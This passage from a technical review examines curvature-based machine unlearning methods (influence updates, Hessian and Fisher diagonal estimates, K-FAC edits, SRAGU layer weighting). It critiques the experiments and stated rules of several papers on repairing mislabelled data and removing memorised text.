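The unlearning rate $\tau$ is a small number that the developer must choose, and every weight gets the same one. For CIFAR-10, Warnecke and colleagues set it to 0.00002. This amounts to treating every weight as if its curvature were 50,000, or 1 for each training picture, since their loss is a sum over 50,000 pictures. (*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) gives the second-order update for an averaged loss, in which deleting one of $n$ examples means changing its weight in the average by $-1/n$.)

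A developer can also compute the correction from the gradient of the remaining data instead of the deleted data. Both methods give the same weights at an exact minimum, but training usually stops a little short of it, and then the results can differ. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) compared methods of both kinds on six datasets. The correction from the remaining data came closer to a retrained model's accuracy on the deleted examples, while the correction from the deleted data was faster, especially on large datasets.

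### How much the Hessian helps

The second-order derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but in a deep network the curvature is almost zero in some directions and negative in others. Dividing by near-zero curvature gives a step far too large for the approximation to hold. Dividing by negative curvature reverses the step, so the update makes the forget loss worse. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) concludes from such problems that influence updates are ineffective for deep networks in practice.

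The experiments by Warnecke and colleagues are more favourable than that, but they also suggest that the Hessian adds little outside convex problems. For logistic regression, the second-order update left a gradient about ten times smaller than any other method's on three of four datasets. Warnecke and colleagues also planted a telephone number in *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a text-generating network with 3.3 million weights on the book. The first-order and second-order updates both made the number impossible to extract, and the second-order update preserved accuracy slightly better.

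Their third experiment repaired flipped labels in CIFAR-10 by changing only the fully connected layers at the end of a convolutional network. With 2,500 flipped labels, both updates brought held-out accuracy close to that of a clean network. The first-order update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update 20.8 seconds, so they recommend the first-order one, along with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither update could repair 10,000 flipped labels.

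One reason for the small difference may be that nobody computes $H^{-1}g$ exactly in a large network. Warnecke and colleagues first scale the loss down so that its curvatures are below 1, and then add up the terms of a series. For a single weight with scaled curvature $h$, the series is

$$\frac{1}{h}=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$$

The first 20 terms add up to almost exactly the right answer, 2, when $h$ is 0.5, but they add up to 19.8 instead of 1,000 when $h$ is 0.001. Stopping the series early therefore limits how far the flattest weights can move, as does the small constant that Warnecke and colleagues add to the curvature to keep the calculation stable.

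### Why flat weights move furthest

If the Hessian had entries only on its diagonal, the influence update would treat each weight separately:

$$\theta^u_i-\theta^*_i=-\frac{g_i}{h_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the forget loss at weight $i$, and $h_i$ is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian. If the gradient is 1, a weight moves by 1 when its curvature is 1 and by 0.01 when its curvature is 100. Malekmohammadi and colleagues cite this as a reason to pick low-curvature weights for unlearning.

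But the distance that a weight travels is a poor measure of its usefulness. A weight may have to move a long way because small changes to it achieve very little. What matters is how much the loss on the corrected data falls. If $F$ itself curves only slightly, moving one weight by $d$ changes that loss by about

$$g\,d+\tfrac{1}{2}h\,d^2$$

The best choice of $d$ is $-g/h$, the influence update. It lowers the loss by a net $g^2/(2h)$, because the forget loss falls by $g^2/h$ while the loss on the original data rises by half as much.

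A method with a fixed step size $s$ moves the weight by $-s\,g$ instead, whatever its curvature, and gains

$$s\,g^2\left(1-\frac{s\,h}{2}\right)$$

Now take two weights, A with a curvature of 1 and B with a curvature of 100:

| Gradient at A | Gradient at B | Step | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Best for each weight | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 10 | Best for each weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
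| 1 | 10 | Fixed, $s=0.005$ | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 10 | Fixed, $s=0.03$ | 0.030 | −1.5 |

If the two weights have equal gradients and each takes its best step, the flat weight is a hundred times more useful than the sharp one. If the sharp weight has ten times the gradient, they are equally useful. With that larger gradient, a small fixed step instead makes the sharp weight 75 times more useful, but a larger fixed step overshoots and makes the loss worse.

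These numbers are illustrative, but the formulas hold for any pair of weights whose loss is roughly quadratic. For B to be the better choice, its gradient must be more than ten times A's under the best step, but only 16% larger under a fixed step of 0.005. A developer therefore can't choose which weights to change from curvature alone, and also needs the forget-loss gradient and the step size. The same experiment may favour flat weights under one update and sharp weights under another.

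### Measuring the curvature of each weight

The full Hessian of a ResNet-18 is far too large to store, but a computer can multiply it by a chosen vector $v$ without constructing it. The computer calculates the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$ and differentiates the result. According to *Simplified Quadratic Gradient* (2022), this takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients.

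One product is not enough to read off the diagonal, because each entry of $Hv$ mixes the curvature of one weight with its interactions with all the others. Random probes separate them. Let $z$ be a vector whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

$$\mathrm{diag}(H)=\mathbb{E}[z\odot Hz]$$

because the $i$-th entry of $z\odot Hz$ is

$$h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}\,z_i z_j$$

and $z_i z_j$ averages to zero, as *SANIA* (2023) proves in a few lines. Suppose that A and B, with curvatures of 1 and 100, have an interaction of 5. The probe (1, 1) gives estimates of 6 and 105, while the probe (1, −1) gives −4 and 95. Their averages are exactly 1 and 100.

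This method, Hutchinson's estimator, is the most widely used one for estimating the diagonal, according to *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* (Musco, 2022). Its relative error is largest for the low-curvature weights that a flat-weight rule is meant to select. In the example, each probe is off by 5 at both weights, which is 5% of B's curvature but 500% of A's. Averaging over more probes reduces the error by the square root of their number, so with 100 probes the typical error is 0.5, still half of A's curvature.

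In a large network, many tiny interactions add up. If each of the 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 had an interaction of 0.001 with each of the others, an estimate from a single probe would typically be off by about 3.3 at each weight.

The average curvature of a whole layer is easier to estimate than the curvature at each weight, because errors at different weights partly cancel. *PyHessian* (2019) uses the same kind of probes to estimate the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, by averaging $z\cdot Hz$. Dividing a layer's share of the trace by its number of weights gives the layer's average curvature.

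Malekmohammadi and colleagues say that the computation needed for the diagonal is proportional to the number of weights, which is right for one probe on a fixed amount of data. But *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) used 100 probes. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, that would take about as much computation as 200 rounds of training, and retraining may take less. The developer therefore has to use fewer pictures or fewer probes and accept a noisier estimate. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) describes the same trade-off for language models.

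#### Gauss-Newton and Fisher approximations

For a network with a single output $f$, the curvature that one example adds at a weight $w$ has two parts:

$$\ell''(f)\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^2+\ell'(f)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w^2}$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation avoids negative curvature because it keeps only the first part of the Hessian, which is never negative for the usual losses. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) estimates the approximation's diagonal with the same random probes, so this takes a similar amount of compute.

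The approximation discards a term containing $\ell'(f)$, which is large when the network's prediction is far from the label. The approximation is therefore least reliable for examples that the network gets wrong, including pictures whose wrong labels it hasn't memorised. In the last layer the approximation is exact, because the class scores depend linearly on the weights and the discarded term is zero.

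Computing the Fisher diagonal takes one pass over the data and no second derivatives. Each example's gradient must be squared before averaging over the batch, because gradients of opposite sign can otherwise cancel.

The choice of labels also matters. The Fisher matches the expected curvature if the labels come at random from the network's own predictions. Many implementations use the labels in the dataset, which can give very different values. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. At the bias for cat, the gradient is −0.1 if the label is cat and 0.9 if it isn't, while the second derivative is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases. Labels drawn from the predictions give the right average:

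$$0.9\times 0.1^2+0.1\times 0.9^2=0.09$$

If the dataset labels the picture as a cat, the squared gradient is 0.01, a ninth of the correct value. If the dataset gives it another label, perhaps a wrong one, the squared gradient is 0.81, nine times the correct value. So a Fisher diagonal computed on mislabelled pictures measures both how sharp the loss is and how badly the network fits their labels.

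The link between the two quantities also gives a baseline for rules based on curvature. Suppose the forget set is a random sample of $m$ of the $N$ training examples, and the Fisher diagonal at some weight is $f$. The individual gradients average to zero, so the square of their sum over the forget set is typically about $mf$. The curvature of the whole loss is about $Nf$. The expected gain from the best step is then

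$$\frac{g^2}{2h}\approx\frac{mf}{2Nf}=\frac{m}{2N}$$

For 2,500 examples out of 50,000 this is 0.025 at every weight, flat or sharp. With a small fixed step $s$, the gain is about $s\,m f$, which is larger for sharp weights. So when the forget set is random and the Fisher is accurate, curvature gives no reason to prefer flat weights. Mislabelled examples can differ from this baseline because their gradients may agree with each other. If many cats are labelled "dog", they will all push some weights in the same direction, and those weights will stand out in the gradients.

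### Interactions between weights

Every rule based on the Hessian diagonal ignores interactions between weights. This makes no difference when the mask allows only one weight to change, since the others stay fixed, but the error can be large when more weights can change.

Two weights that do almost the same job might each have a curvature of 1, with an interaction of 0.9 between them. Raising both changes the network's output a good deal, but raising one and lowering the other changes it very little. If the forget-loss gradient is 1 at the first weight and −1 at the second, the full influence update moves them by −10 and 10, for a gain of 10. A rule that uses only the diagonal of the curvature matrix moves them by −1 and 1, for a gain of 1.9, because the weights' individual curvatures don't show that this combined direction is very flat.

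The same example shows why a developer shouldn't compute the full influence update and then apply a mask. Moving the first weight by −10 while freezing the second would raise the loss by 40, because the second weight's change is no longer there to balance the first. The right update for the first weight alone is −1, which lowers the loss by 0.5. Likewise, the update for a selected layer should use the inverse of that layer's own part of the Hessian.

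*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* points to evidence that the Hessian of a trained network is often close to diagonal. If so, little would be lost by ignoring interactions between weights. But each weight in a ResNet-18 can interact with more than 11 million others, and even if each interaction is tiny, their combined effect can matter when an update changes many weights at once.

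### The same network with different curvatures

Ranking layers by average curvature has a further problem, even when the measurements are perfect. Many networks pass each layer's output through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. A developer can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing the function the network computes.

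The curvatures do change. A weight that has grown from 0.5 to 5 must move ten times as far to have the same effect. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, show that when the first layer is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the second divided by $\alpha$, derivatives scale as follows:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\times\,1/\alpha$ | $\times\,\alpha$ |
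| Hessian diagonal | $\times\,1/\alpha^2$ | $\times\,\alpha^2$ |

Setting $\alpha=10$ divides the first layer's Hessian diagonal by 100 and multiplies the second layer's by 100. Averages of 2 and 20, for example, would become 0.02 and 2,000. With $\alpha=0.1$, they would instead become 200 and 0.2, so the second layer would go from being the sharper one to the flatter one. A rule that picks the layer with the lowest or highest average would then choose a different layer, even though the network's predictions are unchanged.

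The best-step gain $g^2/(2h)$ doesn't depend on how the layers are scaled, because rescaling divides both $g^2$ and $h$ in the first layer by $\alpha^2$. The full influence update also has the same effect after rescaling, since $g/h$ grows by the same factor as the weights. A ranking by curvature alone does depend on scaling, even when the argument for it comes from the influence update. The first-order update does too. With $\alpha = 10$, the same unlearning rate moves the first layer's weights a tenth as far, when they would need to move ten times as far.

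Dinh and colleagues were arguing against a different use of curvature, the theory that networks at flat minima perform better on new data. They proved that misleading scales are possible but did not show how often training produces them. The usual ways of setting initial weights and penalising large ones may keep layers at comparable scales.

But scale matters in practice in networks with normalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that under weight normalisation, which divides a group of weights by its length, the group can grow or shrink without changing the function. The batch normalisation in a ResNet-18 has a similar effect on the layers before it. The average curvature of such a layer depends partly on how large its weights happened to be at the end of training.

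A simple remedy is to multiply each curvature by the square of the weight. If rescaling makes a weight 10 times larger, its square becomes 100 times larger and its curvature 100 times smaller, so the product stays the same. This product measures how the loss responds to a percentage change in the weight. A developer can also test a selection rule by rescaling two neighbouring layers and checking that the rule still selects the same layer.

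### Single examples and averages

The meaning of "sharp" also depends on which examples the loss is measured on. Earlier research found that the loss on a memorised example is usually sharp, because the network needs precise weights to reproduce it. This seems to be a reason to change sharp weights when unlearning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples.

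Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 pictures, and the loss on each has a curvature of 100 along its own direction in weight space and none along the others'. The average curvature along each of these directions is then only 0.1, whereas a direction with a curvature of 5 for every picture still averages 5. Memorised details therefore lie in directions that are sharp for one example and flat for the dataset. A rule that chooses sharp weights on the forget set could select the same weights as a rule that chooses flat weights on the whole training set.

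Merullo and colleagues used this idea to edit weights without a forget set. For one weight matrix, they collect the second moments of the inputs, $A$, and of the gradients at the outputs, $G$, and use them to approximate the layer's Fisher matrix. This approximation, called K-FAC, includes interactions between weights, which the diagonal approximation leaves out. Each pair of an eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ and an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ gives one direction, a pattern of changes to the whole matrix. Its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They rank the directions by this product, keep enough of the top ones to account for a set share of the total curvature, and delete the rest from the matrix.

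Rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect this ranking, because it multiplies every curvature in the matrix by the same factor.

#### Removing memorised labels

One of their tests closely resembles repairing wrong labels. They gave random labels to 10% of the training pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on the result. They then edited the first and last of its 12 blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they simplified the same matrices by singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the directions with the largest weights and uses no information about the loss.

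| Network | Wrong label predicted, mislabelled training pictures | Right label predicted, same pictures | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The edit removed nearly all the memorised wrong labels, and the network then classified most of the affected pictures correctly, even though the method had no list of them. Held-out accuracy improved by 4.7 points. A network trained without any wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad labels. SVD removed just as many wrong labels but repaired much less of the damage, which is evidence that curvature helped choose what to keep.

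#### Removing memorised text

The other main test used OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Merullo and colleagues collected passages that the model could complete word for word, along with a separate set of famous quotations. They edited three of the model's 32 layers (23 to 25). They also tested BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns a mask over individual weights from examples of memorised text.

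| Model | Exact recitation, training text | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

K-FAC and SVD, the two edits that work without a forget set, suppressed the quotations far better than BalancedSubnet, which had trained only on the other passages. But SVD did about as well as K-FAC, with slightly lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better). In a smaller model with 1 billion weights, K-FAC had a clearer lead, with 27.7% of quotations still recited exactly, compared with 39.6% for SVD. The case for using curvature is therefore stronger in the image network than in the larger language model.

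The model also lost abilities it was meant to keep. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, while BalancedSubnet left it at 61.0%. In one problem, the edited model reasoned correctly until the last line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on naming the heads of companies, but barely changed on the most common kinds of fact.

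Logical reasoning stayed between 95% and 106% of its original level, and the model still answered factual questions well when the prompt contained the relevant text. Low average curvature thus identifies weight directions that few examples use, and these can hold rare but correct knowledge as well as memorised passages. When the bad data are known, the forget-loss gradient can help distinguish the two, but the K-FAC edit doesn't use it.

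Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trying different ones and measuring memorisation. Within those layers, they removed directions that combine many weights, so these experiments don't establish that a developer should choose flat layers or flat individual weights. They also deleted the directions outright, whereas most unlearning methods adjust weights by gradient steps. They don't claim that the memorised data are permanently removed, since further training may bring them back.

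Curvature can also be measured with respect to the input, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a picture. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this curvature to study image generators. A model changes to a memorising one at the point in training when curvature on the training data separates from curvature on held-out data, although memorisation is already high by then. The curvature for an individual picture doesn't reflect how many copies of it the training set contained. The measure may help a developer notice that a model has begun to memorise, but it doesn't identify the weights responsible.

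## Ranking whole layers by average sharpness

Malekmohammadi and colleagues use the Hessian diagonal to choose one whole layer to update. Their paper gives the selection rule in two opposite forms, one that picks the sharpest layer and one that picks the flattest.

### The procedure

The method starts from a network trained on data that still contain the wrong labels. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the Hessian diagonal of the training loss at the trained weights.
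2. Average the entries over each layer.
3. Choose one layer by this average and freeze all the others.
4. Change the chosen layer with one first-order influence update.

For a layer $l$ with $n_l$ weights, the average sharpness and the update are

$$\bar h_l=\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i\in l}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i^2},\qquad \theta^u_l=\theta^*_l-\tau\,g_l$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $g_l$ the forget-loss gradient at that layer's weights and $\tau$ the unlearning rate.

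The forget set barely affects which layer the method chooses, because it is only a small part of the training data being averaged over (5% in the main experiments). If the developer later found another 2,500 wrong labels in the same network, the method would choose the same layer again, even if the new errors were in different classes.

The Fisher diagonal helps to explain what the average measures. In a fully connected layer, the gradient at a weight is the weight's input $a_j$ times the gradient $\delta_i$ at the output it feeds. For one example, the average squared gradient over the layer is therefore

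$$\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i,j}(\delta_i a_j)^2=\mathrm{mean}(\delta_i^2)\times\mathrm{mean}(a_j^2)$$

With inputs of 1 and 3 and output gradients of 0.5 and 0.1, the mean squared input is 5 and the mean squared gradient is 0.13, so the average sharpness is 0.13 × 5 = 0.65. A layer is therefore sharp on average when its inputs are large and the loss is sensitive to its outputs, but neither property indicates where the network stored the wrong labels.

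### Two opposite rules

| Part of the paper | Weights or layer to update |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Largest Hessian diagonal |
| Introduction | Weights in a wide, flat area of the loss |
| Method section | Smallest Hessian diagonal |
| Experimental setup | Layer with the largest average |
| MNIST figure | Layer with the smallest average gains most |
| Conclusion | Lowest sharpness |

Malekmohammadi and colleagues posted the paper on 8 April 2025 and revised it on 24 April. The revision still contains both rules and was the latest version as of January 2026.

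They probably meant the smallest value, since both of their theoretical arguments and their only layer-by-layer measurement support that reading. But the sentence in the setup describes their experimental procedure, and they never name the layer they updated on CIFAR-10. If their code followed that sentence, the CIFAR-10 results support updating the sharpest layer, while the MNIST result supports updating the flattest.

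### The argument from the influence update

The full influence update, $-H^{-1}g$, tends to move flat weights furthest, so Malekmohammadi and colleagues see updating only the flattest weights as an approximation that takes less computation. But the distance a weight moves is a poor guide to how much moving it helps, as the comparison of weights A and B showed. Their experiments also use the first-order update instead of the full one. With a fixed step, the sharp weight could be the better choice at a small step size but overshoot at a larger one. The same applies to whole layers, so the best layer may depend on the unlearning rate. Malekmohammadi and colleagues don't report the rate they used or whether they tuned it for each layer.

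A flat layer's success may also be due to its size. The largest layers of a ResNet-18 have 2,359,296 weights each, 460 times as many as its last layer. With that many weights, a layer can have a large total gradient even if its average curvature is low. Comparing the chosen layer with others of similar size would separate the effect of size from that of flatness.

### The argument from relearning

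The other justification concerns an attacker who fine-tunes the repaired network on a few of the forgotten examples to bring the old behaviour back. Malekmohammadi and colleagues model the defence as a contest, in which the developer chooses weights $\theta$ that keep the forget loss $F$ low even after the worst possible change $\epsilon$ of limited size:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}F(\theta+\epsilon)+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

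$L_r$ is the loss on the retain set. The first term has the same form as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Weights in a wide minimum of the forget loss should therefore resist relearning. Malekmohammadi and colleagues then assume that weights in a wide minimum of the training loss cannot also be in a wide minimum of the forget loss, because the two losses conflict. Under this assumption, the weights for which the training loss is flattest need changing most.

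The assumption is false in general. Both losses are flat along a weight that hardly affects the output on any picture, and a trained network has many such directions. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which trained networks had high curvature in a few directions and almost none in many others.

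For wrong labels, the case in the experiments, the assumption fails in a more basic way. The usual classification loss for a label $y$ is $-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. Correcting a label leaves the picture unchanged, so the logarithm cancels. If $y$ is the wrong label and $\tilde y$ the right one, the forget loss becomes

$$F=\sum_{x\in D_f}\left(z_y(x)-z_{\tilde y}(x)\right)$$

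A cat labelled "dog" that scores 9 for dog and 4 for cat adds 9 − 4 = 5 to this loss. If the scores were reversed, it would add −5, and a wider gap would lower the loss further. Because the last layer's weights affect the scores linearly, the loss has no minimum in that layer, wide or narrow.

In a ReLU network with fixed normalisation, the scores are piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer. The forget loss then has zero curvature in every layer, except at the points where a unit switches on or off. Adding it to the training loss doesn't change any layer's curvature at the trained weights, so a layer that is flat for the original training loss is equally flat for the corrected loss. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption. An attacker's small change of length $\rho$ raises the forget loss by at most about $\rho$ times the length of that loss's gradient, so vulnerability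 depends on the gradient, which average sharpness doesn't measure.

An attacker can also fine-tune the layers that the developer froze. Malekmohammadi and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so only their theoretical argument supports their claim of robustness.

Other researchers disagree that a flat forget minimum is the right target. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) show that SAM loses its usual resistance to memorising noise when it fits the forget set. Their algorithm, Sharp MinMax, is designed to produce flatness for the retained data but sharpness for the forgotten data. They designed it to improve forgetting rather than to prevent relearning, so both proposals could be right for their own problems.

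### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Malekmohammadi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 28,938 weights on MNIST data with wrong labels in several classes. They applied the first-order update to each of its four layers in turn. Layer 3 had the lowest average sharpness, and updating it improved held-out accuracy more than updating any other layer, including the last.

This is their best-controlled comparison, because only the layer changes. They call it proof that the flattest weights matter most for unlearning, but choosing one of the four layers at random would find the best one a quarter of the time. The same test on a ResNet-18, which has 21 convolutional and fully connected layers, would be much harder to pass by luck.

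On CIFAR-10, they compared a selected layer of a ResNet-18 with two alternatives: the same update on the last layer, and several rounds of fine-tuning all the weights on the retain set. The wrong labels were either spread over the classes or all in class 9 (trucks). These are the held-out accuracies, in percent, with the spreads they report:

| Wrong labels | Held-out pictures | Fine-tuning | Last layer | Selected layer |
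|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500, several classes | All classes | 84.02 ± 0.82 | 85.21 ± 1.02 | 86.71 ± 0.65 |
| 5,000, several classes | All classes | 83.04 ± 1.2 | 84.34 ± 0.92 | 85.60 ± 1.1 |
| 2,500, all in class 9 | Other nine classes | 82.12 ± 0.91 | 85.34 ± 0.74 | 86.71 ± 1.2 |
| 2,500, all in class 9 | Class 9 | 72.02 ± 1.1 | 74.31 ± 0.98 | 75.61 ± 0.84 |

The selected layer beats the last layer in every row, by 1.3 to 1.5 points. The paper omits the number of runs and the meaning of the spreads, and both affect whether these gains could be due to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the gains are 2.0 to 2.8 times their standard error, so they are probably real. With three runs, the ratio falls to between 1.5 and 2.1. If the spreads are standard errors, the ratio is only about 1. The last two rows come from the same experiment, so the table contains at most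 three independent comparisons.

The mean of 86.71 appears twice, in different experiments and with different spreads. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

The gains over fine-tuning are larger, at 2.6 to 4.6 points, but they are weaker evidence about the choice of layer. Fine-tuning used only the retain set, while the one-step update also used the correct labels of the mislabelled pictures, which may account for part of the gain.

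The paper doesn't give the accuracy before unlearning or the accuracy of a retrained reference, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy was recovered. If accuracy started at 84% and retraining would reach 87%, a result of 86.71% would recover 90% of the loss. If retraining would reach 94%, the same result would recover only 27%. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels reached 95.53% on nine of the classes. Their training procedure may have been better, though, so the leftover wrong labels may not explain the whole gap between 95.53% and 86.71%.

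Two other comparisons would have tested the rule more directly. Applying the same first-order update to a randomly chosen layer would have shown whether average sharpness does better than chance. Updating all the weights this way, as Warnecke and colleagues originally did, would have shown whether selecting a layer helps at all. Naming the CIFAR-10 layer and giving its sharpness rank would also have shown which of the two opposite rules the experiment tested.

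### Curvature inside a layer

Averaging over a layer can also hide differences in curvature between directions within it. The average of the Hessian diagonal equals the average curvature over any full set of perpendicular directions in the layer's weight space. A layer with 50 directions of curvature 20 and 950 of curvature zero has an average of 1, the same as a layer with 1,000 directions of curvature 1. An editor could remove flat directions from the first layer without touching the sharp ones, but not from the second, where every direction has the same curvature.

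Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature in individual directions, in a problem similar to the CIFAR-10 one above. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-20, a small relative of the ResNet-18, until it fitted every label. Then, for one layer at a time, they calculated the exact Fisher matrix and kept only the part of the layer's weights in the sharpest directions.

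In the first layer, the sharpest directions preserved performance on correctly labelled pictures better than they preserved the memorised wrong labels. The edited network also gave some mislabelled pictures their true labels. In the second-to-last convolutional layer, the two kinds of information separated well when Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix from only correctly labelled pictures, but less well when they used a sample of the full training set, including the mislabelled pictures. When they ranked directions across all the layers together, the sample that included mislabelled pictures gave no useful separation.

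Malekmohammadi and colleagues calculate curvature on the full training loss, including the pictures with wrong labels, which worked less well in these experiments than leaving them out. A developer who already knows which labels are wrong can exclude those pictures from the curvature estimate with no extra work.

The same study found clear differences between layers when the bad data were 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real pictures, while the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their training labels. In the last layer, accuracy on both real pictures and noise images rose as more directions were kept, so no number of directions preserved the first without the second. Bernstein and colleagues didn't test whether a layer's average curvature predicts this difference. They also stress that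 their edit suppresses memorised examples in general and cannot delete chosen ones.

Their tests on single pictures suggest when the "largest value" rule might make sense. They calculated a Fisher matrix for one mislabelled picture and deleted its sharpest directions from the weights. The network then gave that picture its true label more often than its wrong one. After they deleted nine directions, the network still gave 99.8% of the other mislabelled pictures their wrong labels. So sharp directions can be the right ones to change if the curvature comes from the bad example alone, but Malekmohammadi and colleagues averaged over the whole training set.

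### Weighting layers by the spectrum of their weights

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRAGU, a method that scores each layer using its weight matrix rather than the curvature of the loss. Layers whose matrices have a certain statistical pattern get more of the update. SRAGU weights the layers instead of applying a mask of zeros and ones, so all of them can still change.

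SRAGU builds on an earlier method, Adaptive Gradient Unlearning (AGU), which scores each weight $j$ by its average squared gradient $R_j$ on the forget set. SRAGU multiplies this score by a number $\nu_l$ for the weight's layer. To find $\nu_l$, it takes the layer's weight matrix $W_l$, which has $m$ rows, and computes the eigenvalues of $W_l^\top W_l/m$. It then fits a power law, $p(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\xi_l}$, to the largest 10% of them. A small exponent $\xi_l$ means that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. The exponent determines the layer's weighting:

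$$\nu_l=\sigma\big(2(4-\xi_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(2(\xi_l-2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weighting peaks at 0.78 when the exponent is 3 and falls to 0.49 at 2 or 4. Partohaghighi and colleagues interpret layers with exponents below 2 as undertrained and those with exponents above 4 as overfitted, and they reduce the updates to both. SRAGU then divides all the scores by the largest and uses the results to scale the gradient steps.

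Multiplying a whole layer by 10 multiplies all its eigenvalues by 100 but leaves the power-law exponent the same, so SRAGU's layer weighting avoids the rescaling problem that affects average sharpness. But the exponent is hard to estimate for small layers. With ten classes, the last layer of a ResNet-18 has only ten usable eigenvalues, so the largest 10% is a single number, which can't be fitted with a power law.

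#### Tests of SRAGU

Partohaghighi and colleagues tested deleting correctly labelled examples, mostly 10% of the training set. They report retained accuracy on held-out data and the largest difference, over all forgotten pictures, between the predictions of the unlearned network and the retrained reference. The difference for each picture is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which can range from 0 to 2.

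An ablation on CIFAR-10 changed only the layer weighting. The forget set contained the 10% of examples whose gradients aligned most closely with the average training gradient.

| Layer weighting | Retained accuracy, held-out | Largest difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.81% | 0.170 |
| Reduced for exponents below 2 | 64.84% | 0.092 |
| Reduced for exponents above 4 | 64.85% | 0.065 |
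| Both (SRAGU) | 64.87% | 0.032 |

Retained accuracy is almost the same with SRAGU as with AGU, but SRAGU's predictions are much closer to those of the retrained reference. In a membership inference test with the same kind of deletion, the attack scored 0.698 on AGU, 0.554 on SRAGU and 0.504 on the retrained reference, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. SRAGU took 1,205 seconds on average across the datasets, compared with 788 for AGU and 18,472 for retraining.

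These results would be good evidence for choosing layers carefully if the numbers were consistent. Five experiments in the paper use the same dataset, network, share of deleted examples and way of choosing them, but report very different held-out accuracies:

| Experiment | Retrained reference | AGU | SRAGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 74.25% | 62.61% | 62.98% |
| Different ways of choosing the forget set | 67.91% | 64.21% | 64.86% |
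| Different shares of deleted data | 91.21% | 64.82% | 64.87% |
| Ablation | 65.21% | 64.82% | 64.87% |
| Accuracy during unlearning, after 120 steps | – | 91.58% | 92.98% |

In the test of different shares, SRAGU's largest difference from the reference is again 0.032, although the two networks' held-out accuracies are 26 points apart. Networks with such different accuracies are unlikely to differ so little on all 5,000 forgotten pictures. The main comparison also lists a difference of 0.151 between the retrained reference and itself, which should be zero.

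The description of the method has similar problems. The printed update subtracts the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, so it would make the network fit those examples better. The layer weightings in the results go up to 0.95, above the formula's maximum of 0.78. Partohaghighi and colleagues use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, but they don't explain how they combine it with their gradient scaling. If they scale the gradients before this division, AdamW cancels most of the scaling.

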